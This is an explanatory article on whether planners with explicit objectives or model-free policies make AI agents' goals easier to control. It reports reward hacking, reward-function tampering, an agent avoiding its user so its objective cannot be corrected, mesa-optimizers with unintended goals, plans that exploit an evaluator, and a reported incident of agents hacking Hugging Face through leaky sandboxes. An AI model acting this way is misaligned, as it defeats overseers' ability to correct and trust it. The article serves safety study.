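# Planners with explicit objectives and model-free policies: which makes an AI agent's goals easier to control?

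## How planners and policies choose what to do

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Game-playing programs, warehouse robots and assistants that operate a computer are all agents. Engineers have two broad ways to build the part that picks the actions. They can train a neural network to turn each observation directly into an action. Any goal the agent pursues is then spread across the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Or they can have the agent predict what its actions would lead to, give it a separate function that scores those predictions, and have it search for a course of action that scores well.

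The choice between a planner and a model-free policy may affect how far people can control an agent's goals. Some researchers think planners are easier to control because developers can read and replace the component that holds the goal. Others argue that searching hard for a high score turns small mistakes in the score into large mistakes in behaviour. Still others think the design matters less than either group assumes. All three views use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error on a numerical signal.

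### States, rewards and returns

Suppose, for example, that a delivery robot works on one floor of a building. It starts at a charging dock. A hall is east of the dock, a library is east of the hall, and an office is east of the library. A kitchen is north of the hall, and a storeroom is north of the kitchen. The robot can try to move north, south, east or west, but it stays where it is if a wall blocks the way. Its job is to take parcels to the office, and each trip ends on delivery.

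The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the room the robot occupies. An *action* is one of its four moves. After every action comes a *reward*, a single number, and Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, treat this number as the definition of the agent's goal. Suppose the robot gets 1 for entering the office and 0 for everything else. What it should maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards to come, with distant ones counting for less:

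Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that follows the action at time t. The discount rate γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly a reward's weight shrinks with delay. If γ is 0.9, a robot that drives directly from the dock to the office collects its reward on the third move, so its return is 0.9² = 0.81. The return is 0.9 from the hall and 1 from the library.

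Those three figures are *values*. A *value function* estimates the total future reward the agent can expect starting from any state, given how it behaves. A state's value can differ from its reward. Entering the library gives the robot no reward, but the library still has value because the office is next door.

A *policy* maps what the agent observes to an action, or to a probability for each action. Sutton and Barto use the word broadly enough to include a search process. In debates about control, it usually means a neural network that goes from observation to action in one step. A *model-free policy* is such a network trained directly on reward, with no separate learned model of the environment. A *world model* is a learned model that predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a model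 from the real environment by reversibility. An agent can query a model about any state and action, in any order, and return to the same state to try something else, whereas in the real environment it has to continue from wherever its last action left it.

### One decision, made two ways

When the robot is in the hall with a trained model-free policy, its network turns the camera image into four probabilities through layers of multiplication and addition. If these are 0.97 for east and 0.01 for each other direction, the robot goes east. The network makes no prediction about the library, and nobody could point to a line in it that refers to the office. Training made east more probable because going that way from the hall preceded reward on many trips. Some model-free agents instead store an estimated return for each action and take the action with the highest estimate. They also rely on what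 they learned from past rewards, without predicting where each action leads. Kool et al. (2018) describe model-free agents as keeping their values in a cached form that they can retrieve quickly.

A *planner* works out each move when it has to act. At the dock, it might list every sequence of three moves, of which there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Its world model predicts which rooms each sequence would take the robot through. Its *objective*, the function that scores predicted outcomes, gives 1 for the office, discounted as before. Only "east, east, east" reaches the office in three moves, so that plan scores 0.81 and the other 63 score 0. The robot makes the first move of the best plan, checks where it is, discards the rest of the plan and plans again from the hall. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. Replanning at each step takes computing time, but it lets the robot recover when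 a door turns out to be shut or a wheel slips.

Moerland and colleagues describe a planner's solution as local and a trained policy's as global. A planner works out what to do around the current state and usually discards the result afterwards, while a trained policy stores a solution for every state, including states the agent will never visit again.

### Searching when there are too many plans to check

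The robot can check every possible plan when it plans only three moves ahead. For twenty moves, it would have more than a trillion plans to check, and a real motor accepts a continuous range of speeds, so no list of plans could be complete. Planners therefore score a sample of plans and use the scores to decide which plans to try next. Two methods of doing this appear throughout the research on planning agents.

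The *cross-entropy method* suits actions that vary continuously. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, places it among the techniques of model predictive control. For a robot that has to choose a wheel speed at each of the next 12 steps, it might run as follows:

1. Start with 12 bell curves, one for the speed at each step, each with a mean and a spread.
2. Draw 500 plans at random from these curves.
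3. Predict the result of each plan with the world model and score it with the objective.
4. Keep the 50 plans with the best scores, which practitioners call the elites.
5. Reset the mean and spread of every curve to match the elites, so that the next draw falls closer to what scored well.
6. Go back to step 2 for a few more rounds, then carry out the first action of the plan that the final means describe.

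Five rounds would require predicting 2,500 futures to choose one action. The method only needs a score for each plan, so developers can use any scoring function without changing the search. But it can miss a good plan that is far from the early elites.

*Monte Carlo tree search* suits a choice among a limited number of distinct actions, as in a board game. It builds a tree with the current state at the root, where each branch is an action and each node is the state that the action leads to. Sutton and Barto divide each round of the search into four steps:

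1. Selection: go down from the root through the tree built so far, choosing a branch at each node, until the path reaches the tree's edge.
2. Expansion: add one or more new nodes there, for states that untried actions lead to.
3. Simulation: play on from a new node to the end of the game with a quick, simple policy.
4. Backup: carry the resulting return back up the path and update the average for each action along it.

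The selection step does most of the steering. *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024) presents the choice at each node as a multi-armed bandit problem, the predicament of a gambler who has to divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. A common rule takes the action a for which

Q(s, a) + c√(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

is largest. Q(s, a) is the average return after taking a in state s, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and c sets the weight on exploration. With c at 1, an action that has averaged 0.6 over 50 tries scores 0.88, while one that has averaged 0.5 over only 5 tries scores 1.40, so the next round goes to the neglected action. As its count rises its bonus shrinks, and the search drifts back to whatever has the better average. When the time or the budget of nodes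 runs out, the agent takes the root action with the highest average or, to guard against flukes, the one with the most visits.

Sutton and Barto credit tree search with most of Go programs' improvement from weak amateur level in 2005 to grandmaster level in 2015. A variant of it was critical to AlphaGo, which beat an 18-time world champion in 2016. Strong programs of this kind also use learned networks to reduce computation. A *policy prior* is a learned policy that ranks the actions the search should consider first, and a value function can estimate how a game will turn out without playing it to the end. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero combines both with search over the known rules of the game, and MuZero replaces the known rules with a learned model.

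### A new destination

Now the building's manager decides that parcels should go to the storeroom. Every trip so far, in training and in service, has been to the office.

To redirect the planner that checks all three-move plans, a developer changes one line so that the objective gives 1 for the storeroom and 0 for the office. The world model doesn't need to change, because the doors have not moved. At the next decision, "east, north, north" scores 0.81 and every other plan scores 0, so the robot sets off for the storeroom without any practice runs. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) lists this ability to plan for variable goals as one advantage of learning an explicit model.

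The model-free policy has no such line. A developer can change the reward in the training program, but the deployed network does not use that program, so the robot keeps driving to the office until someone retrains it. Retraining is slow at first because the robot turns north from the hall on only one try in a hundred and so rarely reaches the storeroom. Sutton and Barto, using the example of a rat in a maze, observe that a model-free agent can change what it does in a state only by going to that state, acting there, possibly many times, and experiencing the result.

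A developer who expects the destination to change can give the policy a goal as one of its inputs, as in Murphy's general diagram of an agent. If the robot is trained on trips to many different rooms, with the name of the room as an extra input, the developer can redirect it later by changing the name. How well this works for a room that was never a destination in training depends on how the network generalises.

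Changing a planner's goal isn't always a one-line edit either. To save computing time, the robot might look only one move ahead and rely on a learned value function for everything beyond that. After the developer edits the objective, the value function still holds the values it learned when the office was the goal: 1 for the library, 0.9 for the hall and 0.81 for the kitchen. In the hall, a move to the library scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and a move to the kitchen scores 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.73, so the robot drives to the library. From there, entering the office scores 0, because it no longer earns a reward and trips used to end there. Returning to the hall scores 0.81. Bumping into the library wall scores 0.9, because the robot stays in a room with a value of 1, so it keeps bumping into the wall indefinitely. A search two moves deep would have avoided this by finding the storeroom from the hall. With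 the shallower search, the developer has to retrain the value function as well as rewrite the objective.

Psychologists run a version of this experiment on animals to distinguish habits from behaviour that depends on knowing its consequences. In a 1981 study that Sutton and Barto recount, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then removed the lever, gave the rats free pellets and injected some of them with a drug that causes nausea, until those rats refused the pellets. When the lever was returned, no longer connected to the dispenser, the injected rats pressed it less from the start, although pressing had never made them ill. In 1982, Adams varied the amount of training. After the pellets became repellent, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses cut back sharply, while rats that had made 500 pressed much as before. The usual explanation, which some psychologists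 dispute, is that the first group was planning and the second had formed a habit. The difference between the groups appeared only when the value of the food changed.

### Training with a world model and searching when acting

An agent can use a world model in training without searching when it acts, so not every agent with a world model is a planner. Sutton and Barto distinguish *background planning*, which uses simulated experience to improve a policy ahead of time, from *decision-time planning*, which begins when the agent meets a state and ends when it chooses an action for that state. They recommend background planning when an agent has to respond fast, because the slow computation is done in advance.

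The best-known mixed case is Dreamer, a family of agents. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which has three networks that train together while the agent gathers experience. The world model compresses each observation into a *latent state*, a list of numbers that represents the situation, and predicts the latent states and rewards that would follow from further actions. A policy network, the actor, trains on these predicted futures, which run for 16 steps. A value network, the critic, estimates the return beyond that point. The discount rate is 0.997, so a reward counts for half as much if it comes about 230 steps later. With a single configuration, Dreamer beat specialised methods across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human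 examples. Yet when Dreamer acts in its actual environment, it samples from the actor "without lookahead planning", in the paper's words. Murphy notes that its predecessor, PlaNet, did plan when acting.

| System | What training works with | What picks the action |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free policy | Experience in the environment | One pass through the policy |
| Dreamer | Imagined experience from a learned world model | One pass through the policy |
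| AlphaZero | Games played with search over known rules | Tree search, with a learned policy and value function |
| Embed2Control | Experience, used only to fit a world model | Search over the learned model |

The label "model-based" does not distinguish these cases. Moerland and colleagues apply it only to methods that use a model and also learn a policy or value function that covers all states. By that definition, Dreamer is model-based reinforcement learning, but Embed2Control is not, because it only plans over a learned model.

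A developer could replace the reward predictor in a Dreamer-style delivery robot's world model with one that favours the storeroom. The robot would still drive to the office, because its actor does not use the reward predictor when choosing actions. But the developer could then retrain the actor on trips simulated by the world model. According to *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), Dreamer can train its actor and critic this way without further interaction with the environment. Changing the destination would therefore require some computation but no driving, provided the world model had been trained on enough data from the kitchen and the storeroom to simulate them correctly.

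### Four tests of control

"Control" can mean several things, and an agent may allow one kind while ruling out another. The most basic kind is being able to *find the objective*, which means developers can locate and read the part of the agent that determines what it pursues. Watching the agent's behavior is not a reliable way to do this. An online essay, *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, repeats an example from the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah in which one program plays tic-tac-toe by searching through possible continuations for the best move, and another looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically, so nobody could tell from their games which one searches for a win. An agent without a written objective may also still have a goal. A reply to the essay notes that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, two model-free agents that play complex video games, also seem fairly goal-directed.

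Developers also need to *set the objective*, which means giving the agent the goal they intend. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for capturing pieces, because it might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This is *reward hacking*, scoring well on the stated or learned reward while failing to do what the designers intended. Planners can do this too, since somebody has to supply their objective. When nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with giving a helpful answer, developers often train a *reward model*, a network that predicts how good people would judge an outcome to be, and its mistakes become part of the objective.

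Researchers use *retargeting* to mean changing an agent's objective without retraining it. In the storeroom case, developers could retarget the planner with a deep enough search but not the ordinary model-free policy. They could retarget the policy with a destination input, but only within the range of its training.

People ultimately want an agent's behaviour to follow its objective. This can fail even when developers have found, set and changed the objective exactly as they meant to, because a planner scores predictions, which may be wrong. Wei and colleagues discuss *model exploitation*, in which an agent chooses behaviour that looks good only because its model is mistaken. For example, a robot whose objective correctly names the storeroom can spend all night pushing against a locked door if its world model predicts that the door will open.

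## The case for planning toward a stated objective

The best-known advocate of planners is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. He was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to build AMI Labs, a company focused on agents that plan with learned world models. He argues that people could control such agents because engineers would write the objective themselves and the agent would apply it before every action. Some researchers doubt that LeCun knows what objective to write, but still see advantages in keeping the objective, the world model and the search separate.

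### Objective-driven AI

In the slides for his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) divides an agent into modules. Perception turns sensor readings into an abstract description of the current state, from which the world model makes its predictions. A task objective measures how far the predicted outcome falls short of the goal, and guardrail objectives penalise states that the designers consider unsafe. The agent then looks for the sequence of actions that minimises the sum of these objectives.

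LeCun writes objectives as costs, so low numbers are good. For a plan of T actions, the agent minimises

C(s_T) + G(s₁) + G(s₂) + … + G(s_T)

where s₁ to s_T are the predicted states, C is the task cost and G is the sum of all the guardrail costs. The task cost applies to the end of the plan, while the guardrail costs apply to every state along the way.

Suppose the delivery robot has to take a parcel from the dock to the storeroom, which it can reach only through the hall and the kitchen. Its task cost is the number of moves left to the storeroom when the plan ends. Someone has spilled oil in the kitchen, and a guardrail adds a penalty of 10 for every step the robot spends on a slippery floor. The plan "east, north, north" ends in the storeroom, so its task cost is 0, but it crosses the kitchen, which brings its total to 10. Driving to the hall and staying there has a task cost of 2 and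 no penalty, so the robot waits in the hall. It would cross the oil if the guardrail applied only to the final state, or if the penalty were 1 instead of 10.

The robot may not know whether the floor is slippery. LeCun's design allows for this by having the world model produce a range of plausible futures, and the planner can then minimise either the average cost or the worst-case cost. If there is a 10% chance of oil on the floor, crossing the kitchen has an average cost of 1, so a robot that minimises the average cost crosses, while one that minimises the worst-case cost waits. Designers would have to choose between the two as well as write the guardrail.

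LeCun describes the procedure as identical to model predictive control, and he leaves the search method open. It could be tree search or a gradient-based method, which calculates how the total cost would change if each action changed slightly and then adjusts the actions a little at a time. Training uses the same calculation to adjust a network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and only the plan changes. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), LeCun calls this "inference by optimization" and extends it well beyond robots. For example, a search using a model that predicts the properties of chemical compounds could find the interventions that produce a desired property.

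LeCun proposes planning long tasks at several levels. For a trip from New York University to Paris, the top level would plan large steps, such as reaching the airport and catching a flight. The predicted state "at the airport" would then become the objective for the level below, which would plan to go down to the street and find a taxi. Guardrails would apply at every level, but people would write only the top objective. The agent would generate the lower objectives from its own predictions, and developers could understand them only as well as they could interpret the predicted states.

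### "By design, not by fine-tuning"

In his slides, LeCun calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is further training of an existing network, often with examples of good answers or with human ratings, and it is how developers usually make large language models refuse harmful requests. It makes refusal more probable in situations like the ones the training covered. LeCun's planner would instead calculate a guardrail cost for each plan it considered, even in a situation that never came up in training.

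He supports the contrast with a calculation about language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of error per token, e, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right about 37% of the time and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. LeCun concludes that nobody can make such models controllable without a major redesign. But the formula assumes that errors are independent and permanent, and a model that checks and corrects its work violates both assumptions. The same slides list mathematics and planning among the things these models are not good for, which is no longer true. A planner has a similar problem, because it applies its world model repeatedly and each prediction builds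 on the last.

LeCun has continued to make this claim about design. In a 2025 talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he again called for systems that are controllable and safe by design and said that language models depend on fine-tuning. In a 2026 lecture, he called world models crucial to systems that can take safe and meaningful actions (Brown University, 2026). His company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion that March, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). The company's public description of its work closely follows the Harvard slides. It wants to build systems that are "controllable and safe" and that plan their actions "subject to safety guardrails". These are statements of intent, so they cannot show that the guardrails will work.

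LeCun also treats the failures of existing agents as design faults. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him on a recent series of incidents, including one in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. He called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor human oversight and system design. He said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", but the sandboxes meant to contain them leaked. A planner would also follow its stated objective, even if that meant doing something harmful that its guardrails failed to penalise.

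If the search works properly, the planner returns the plan with the lowest predicted cost of all the plans it examined. This alone doesn't guarantee safety, because whether low predicted cost leads to good behaviour depends on how well the world model predicts and how well the costs measure harm. The architecture does help with control, because developers know where the objective is, can set it directly, and can give the agent a new task by replacing the task cost. LeCun deliberately makes the guardrails, another part of the objective, immutable.

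### Knowing which component is which

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks LeCun's proposal leaves the main problem unsolved, because nobody knows what to put in the cost module to make an agent kind or obedient. But he sees a practical benefit in the architecture even without a solution. Its world model and its value function, which LeCun calls the critic, are separate data structures. Each may consist of a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, but developers know where each structure is in memory, what it does and how training updates it. Byrnes argues that this allows interventions that would make no sense for a single undivided network.

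If a robot spends all night pushing north against a locked storeroom door, its developers can give the world model the current state and the action "north" and see what it predicts. If it predicts that the robot will end up inside the storeroom, the world model is wrong, and more experience with locked doors should correct it. If it correctly predicts that the door will stay shut, the developers can check how the planner scores that outcome. The value function may give the spot in front of the door a high value because the door used to open, in which case they can retrain that function without changing the world model. To do this, they need to understand each component's inputs and outputs, but not the numbers inside it.

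If a model-free policy pushed against the door, its developers could see that the probability of "north" was high, but they would have no separate prediction or score to check.

Separate components also allow developers to freeze the objective while the world model continues learning from everything the robot sees. Developers could also record the score of every plan the robot considered and rejected, and so detect when it had come close to choosing a dangerous one. These benefits depend on the components continuing to do what their labels describe. If the critic learns to make its own predictions, or the world model learns information about what is desirable, changing one component may not change everything developers intended.

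### Less need for a network to learn its own search

An agent designed without search may still learn to search during training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) consider this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an *optimizer* if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A planner fits this definition, as does the training process, which searches through possible weights. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching.

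When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a *mesa-optimizer*. Its objective is whatever worked well during training, which may differ from the reward the developers wrote. In their example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red and earns a reward for reaching a door. It might learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and both goals earn the full reward in training. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, an agent with the second goal would skilfully navigate to the red objects instead of the doors.

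Such an agent would combine the drawbacks of both designs. It could pursue its goal competently in new situations, as a planner can, but the goal would be stored somewhere in its weights, as in a model-free policy. Nobody would have written that goal or known to look for it there.

Hubinger and colleagues explain why training might favour a network of this kind with a simple model. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit cuts the set of remaining options in half. Picking the best of the delivery robot's 64 three-move plans, for example, takes 6 bits, since 2⁶ = 64. Training has P bits to spend, and the agent will face N different situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Training can spend its bits on habits tuned to particular situations, in which case it has to divide them among all N. Or it can spend f(x) bits on building a search into the network, which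 will then supply x bits in whatever situation the network meets. The best amount of learned search is

x* = argmax (P − f(x))/N + x

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression after it largest. The first term is the tuning that each situation receives and the second is the search that the network does for itself when it acts.

Suppose each bit of search uses 10 bits of training, so that f(x) = 10x. The expression then becomes P/N + x(1 − 10/N). If N is below 10, the bracket is negative and any learned search makes the agent worse. If N is exactly 10, search makes no difference. If N is above 10, the bracket is positive and the agent performs best when all the training goes into search. If P is 1,000 bits, training can produce at most 100 bits of search, and the two extremes compare as follows.

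| Situations (N) | Bits per situation with habits only | Bits per situation with learned search only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 50 | 20 | 100 |

The sudden switch at 10 comes from assuming that each added unit of search uses the same amount of the budget. If each unit used more than the last, as with f(x) = x², the best amount of search would be N/2 and would rise gradually with the variety of situations until the budget ran out. In both cases, a more varied world favours learned search. That matters for an assistant or a household robot, which is likely to meet many situations that never occurred in training.

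Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model and acknowledge that its assumptions are questionable. It assumes that building a search takes roughly the same effort however many situations there are, but a good search often relies on knowledge of its domain, so the effort could rise with the variety of situations. It also assumes that situations have nothing in common, although habits learned in one often help in the next. Both assumptions make learned search look more useful than it may be. Other training pressures also matter. Pressure to answer quickly favours habits, while pressure to keep a network small favours search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space than a list of every turn in a long maze.

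Hubinger and colleagues suggest that developers could program the search themselves and have the network supply only the objective. An architecture with built-in tree search "might decrease the benefit of mesa-optimizers", since the network would have less need to do its own search.

The toy model supports this conclusion only with a further premise, that extra optimisation eventually stops helping. Without that premise, if developers add 40 bits of search to every situation, the total rises by 40 whatever x is, so the best x stays the same. Suppose instead that a task requires 60 bits in each of 50 situations and gains nothing from more. With a training budget of 1,000 bits, habits alone supply only 20 bits per situation. If each bit of search takes 10 bits of training, the network has to learn 50 bits of search, which leaves enough training for habits to supply the other 10. If the developers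 provide a tree search worth 40 bits, habits can supply the remaining 20 and the network needs no search of its own. On a task where more search always helps, training would still favour learning one.

If developers programmed the search, they would also know where to find the learned objective. They could train it directly towards the goal they wanted, or restrict its form. The objective could still be wrong, and a network inside the programmed search could still learn a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues mention one way this might happen. People often plan, so a network that has to predict people may learn to reason about planning and then reuse the same machinery for its own choices. An agent that works among people would need a world model that predicts them.

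### Scoring the future with the current objective

A well-written objective is of little use if the agent can rewrite it. An agent that learns from reward might discover that it can get more reward by changing the program that computes the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this *reward function tampering*. They cite a real bug in some versions of the video game Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. An agent could in principle use the bug to set its own score.

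Everitt and colleagues study the problem in a small grid world where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine what a diamond and a rock are worth. The user wants diamonds only, so the intended settings are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. But the settings are squares in the grid, and the agent can flip one by walking onto it.

Suppose the settings are correct and the grid contains one diamond and two rocks. A plan that delivers only the diamond scores 1. A plan that first changes the rock setting to +1 and then delivers everything scores 3, so an ordinary reward-maximising agent tampers with the setting. Now suppose the agent scores both plans using the settings in force when it chooses between them. The first plan still scores 1, but the tampering plan scores 1 − 2 = −1, because each rock counts as −1 even if the agent later changes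 the setting. This agent therefore delivers the diamond and leaves the settings alone.

Everitt and colleagues call the second method *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function, and they trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs that can rewrite their own code. If Θₜ stands for the settings at time t and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) is the reward they assign to state Sₜ, an ordinary agent choosing at time k maximises

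R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

while a current-RF agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

An agent has a reason to tamper with something only if it can change that thing and the change would raise its score. The current-RF agent would score higher if the reward settings Θₖ gave higher rewards, but Θₖ was set before the agent chose its action. The agent can affect Θₖ₊₁ and later settings, but they don't appear in the sum it maximizes. So it has no direct incentive to tamper with the reward settings.

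A planner can quite naturally use its current objective to score the futures it predicts. The developer only has to make sure that it does this, rather than predicting what reward a possibly altered reward program will give later. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter describe the requirement as query access, meaning that the agent must be able to evaluate the reward function on states that have not happened. They believe that most model-based algorithms would be relatively easy to convert to this approach and that model-free ones might be harder.

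An agent can follow the principle without planning, although this is harder. In their own experiment, Everitt and colleagues used a model-free agent that learned one value function for diamonds and another for rocks, and followed whichever one the current settings specified. This current-RF agent didn't tamper, while a standard agent soon learned to. The standard agent collected more reward, but the current-RF agent did much better at the actual task, which was delivering diamonds. The experiment supports the principle, but only in one very small world.

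The future settings could still matter indirectly, because they will determine what the agent does later, and its later actions affect the states it is scoring now. Suppose the settings start out wrong, with rocks counting as +1 and diamonds as −1, and the user will correct them if the agent passes by. An agent that foresees its own change of behaviour can predict that it will stop delivering rocks after the correction. By its current settings that would be a loss, so it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that chooses as though it would always follow its current objective has no reason to avoid the user. It passes by, receives the correction and collects diamonds.

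The difference matters for retargeting, because an agent that anticipates changes to its objective protects that objective from its developers as well as from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two kinds of agent should depend on whether it is more important to protect the reward function or to let the user change it. The delivery robot's simple planner accepts correction because it scores each sequence of moves as if it will carry out the whole sequence, ignoring the possibility that an edit at the dock might send it somewhere else. A more sophisticated planner that predicted its own later decisions could find a reason to avoid the dock.

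Everitt and colleagues prove these results under explicit assumptions. The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose the robot displayed its destination on a screen and staff opened the storeroom only for robots going there. The robot might then gain by changing its objective, because staff would open the door. The reward function must also score states of the world without regard to which objective the agent will hold in them. For agents that foresee their own changes, a third condition is that the settings carry no information about how the world will behave. Otherwise an agent might alter its objective to learn something from the user's reaction. When all three conditions hold, the only reason such an agent can have to influence its reward function is to preserve it.

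Even then, the result covers only tampering with the function itself. An agent can also get unearned reward from a sound reward function by corrupting its input, as in Everitt and colleagues' example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination and stops driving. One remedy they examine is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its current sensor readings. A car that knew it had exploited a bug would not believe it had arrived, so exploiting the bug would earn it no reward. LeCun's costs work similarly, because they apply to the world model's representation of each state.

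This remedy requires the reward function to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, and further training can change how those beliefs are represented. One version of a world model might represent 90% confidence that the car has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour. Developers who update a planner's world model therefore have to check that the reward function still interprets its beliefs correctly.

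## The case against searching for high-scoring plans

A planner with no reason to tamper with its objective can still choose a plan that the objective scores far too highly. In 2022, the AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker argued that this error follows from aiming to find the plan that an evaluator rates highest. A plan that fools the evaluator serves that aim as well as a good plan does, and often better, and a more capable agent is more likely to find such a plan.

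### Looking for the evaluator's mistakes

Turner and Baker imagine an AI meant to make as many diamonds as possible. One part, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan would produce. The developers have to build a good grader and then train the actor to look for plans that the grader rates highly. If that training succeeds completely, the actor will search only for high ratings.

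At first the AI behaves well, because the actor can only come up with ordinary plans and the grader rates those about right. But the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, and developers can check the grader on only a tiny fraction of them. Some of the unchecked plans will get wildly inflated ratings. As the actor gets better at searching, and at working out how the grader rates plans, it becomes more likely to find such a plan. It will then choose that plan over any that really makes diamonds. Turner and Baker call this *grader optimization*. In their view, the developers have aligned the actor with evaluations of diamond production rather than with diamond production itself.

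They show how several graders could fail. A group of very capable people might study each plan for 5,000 years and write down how many diamonds it would make. But a long enough plan could include material that impairs their judgement, so that they stop early and write down a huge number. A formula that counts the diamonds in existence 100 years from now would favour a plan that produces diamonds only for that date, or one whose results the world model gets badly wrong. If the grader relied on a learned concept of a diamond, the top rating might go to another object that activates the concept more strongly than any diamond does.

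Turner and Baker expect the same trouble even if a superintelligent AI's only task is to plant flowers or move a single strawberry, as long as it searches a large space of real-world plans. They blame the design, because if the goal caused the trouble, simple goals should be much safer than complicated ones. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. Both figures are personal judgements based on thought experiments.

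LeCun's planner closely fits the pattern because it searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The delivery robot that checks all 64 three-move plans fits it too, but its objective depends only on whether the robot is in the office, and none of those plans could score well unless the robot was actually there. Turner agrees that the problem should be mild when an agent has few options. It becomes serious when plans are long and varied enough to include writing a persuasive message or building another machine.

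### Two children

Turner and Baker explain the alternative with a story about a mother whose son has been getting into trouble at school. Suppose she could make him care either about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well. They call the first boy value-child and the second evaluation-child. Evaluation-child would use a mental model of his mother to rate each plan, then pick the one with the highest rating.

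For a while, both boys study and behave. Then evaluation-child learns that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher and, without realising it, gives higher ratings to plans that keep her son near the teacher. So he studies a little less and spends more time around the gym. Once he is far more intelligent, he examines his model of her in detail and discovers that writing a strange series of symbols on an unused blackboard, with his head tilted at 63 degrees, gets a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. His goal gives him no reason to ignore this. Value-child could discover the same trick, but it doesn't involve any hard work, so he has no use for it.

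Value-child also evaluates plans, and drops any that he predicts will lead to slacking, but he does this because he wants to work hard. Evaluation-child works hard only to get a good evaluation, so he stops when something else gets a better one.

Evaluation-child exploits the model of his mother in his own head, and never deceives his real mother or interferes with her judgement. Scoring every future with the current objective therefore does not solve this problem, because the agent can leave its objective unchanged and still search for plans that the objective scores too highly.

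Turner and Baker do not oppose planning. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluator, but this is not grader optimization because the person's aim is to have fun. In December 2022 they clarified that the term applies only to agents that mainly or solely optimise the grader's output. They also do not object to grading an agent during training. If developers reward an agent whenever it touches a diamond, the reward will change its network, but the trained agent need not aim at reward. Turner also makes an exception for an evaluator that approves only a plan people have already written out in full. A planner cannot exploit such an evaluator, but developers want planners to find plans they could not have written themselves.

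### The optimizer's curse

Even an agent that knows nothing about its evaluator will tend to pick overrated plans. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. If someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, the estimate for that option is too high on average, even when the estimates as a whole are unbiased. An option can rank first because it is good or because its value was overestimated, and usually both contribute.

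Let V be a plan's true value and ε the error in its score, so the score is S = V + ε. Assume V and ε are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.51 on average. The highest-scoring of 100 plans therefore has an average score of 1.41 × 2.51 ≈ 3.5.

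The average true value of plans with a score of s is

s × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_ε²)

where σ_V² is the variance of the true values and σ_ε² is the variance of the errors. Here both are 1, so a plan is worth half its score on average. The winning plan scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the fraction would fall from a half to a fifth.

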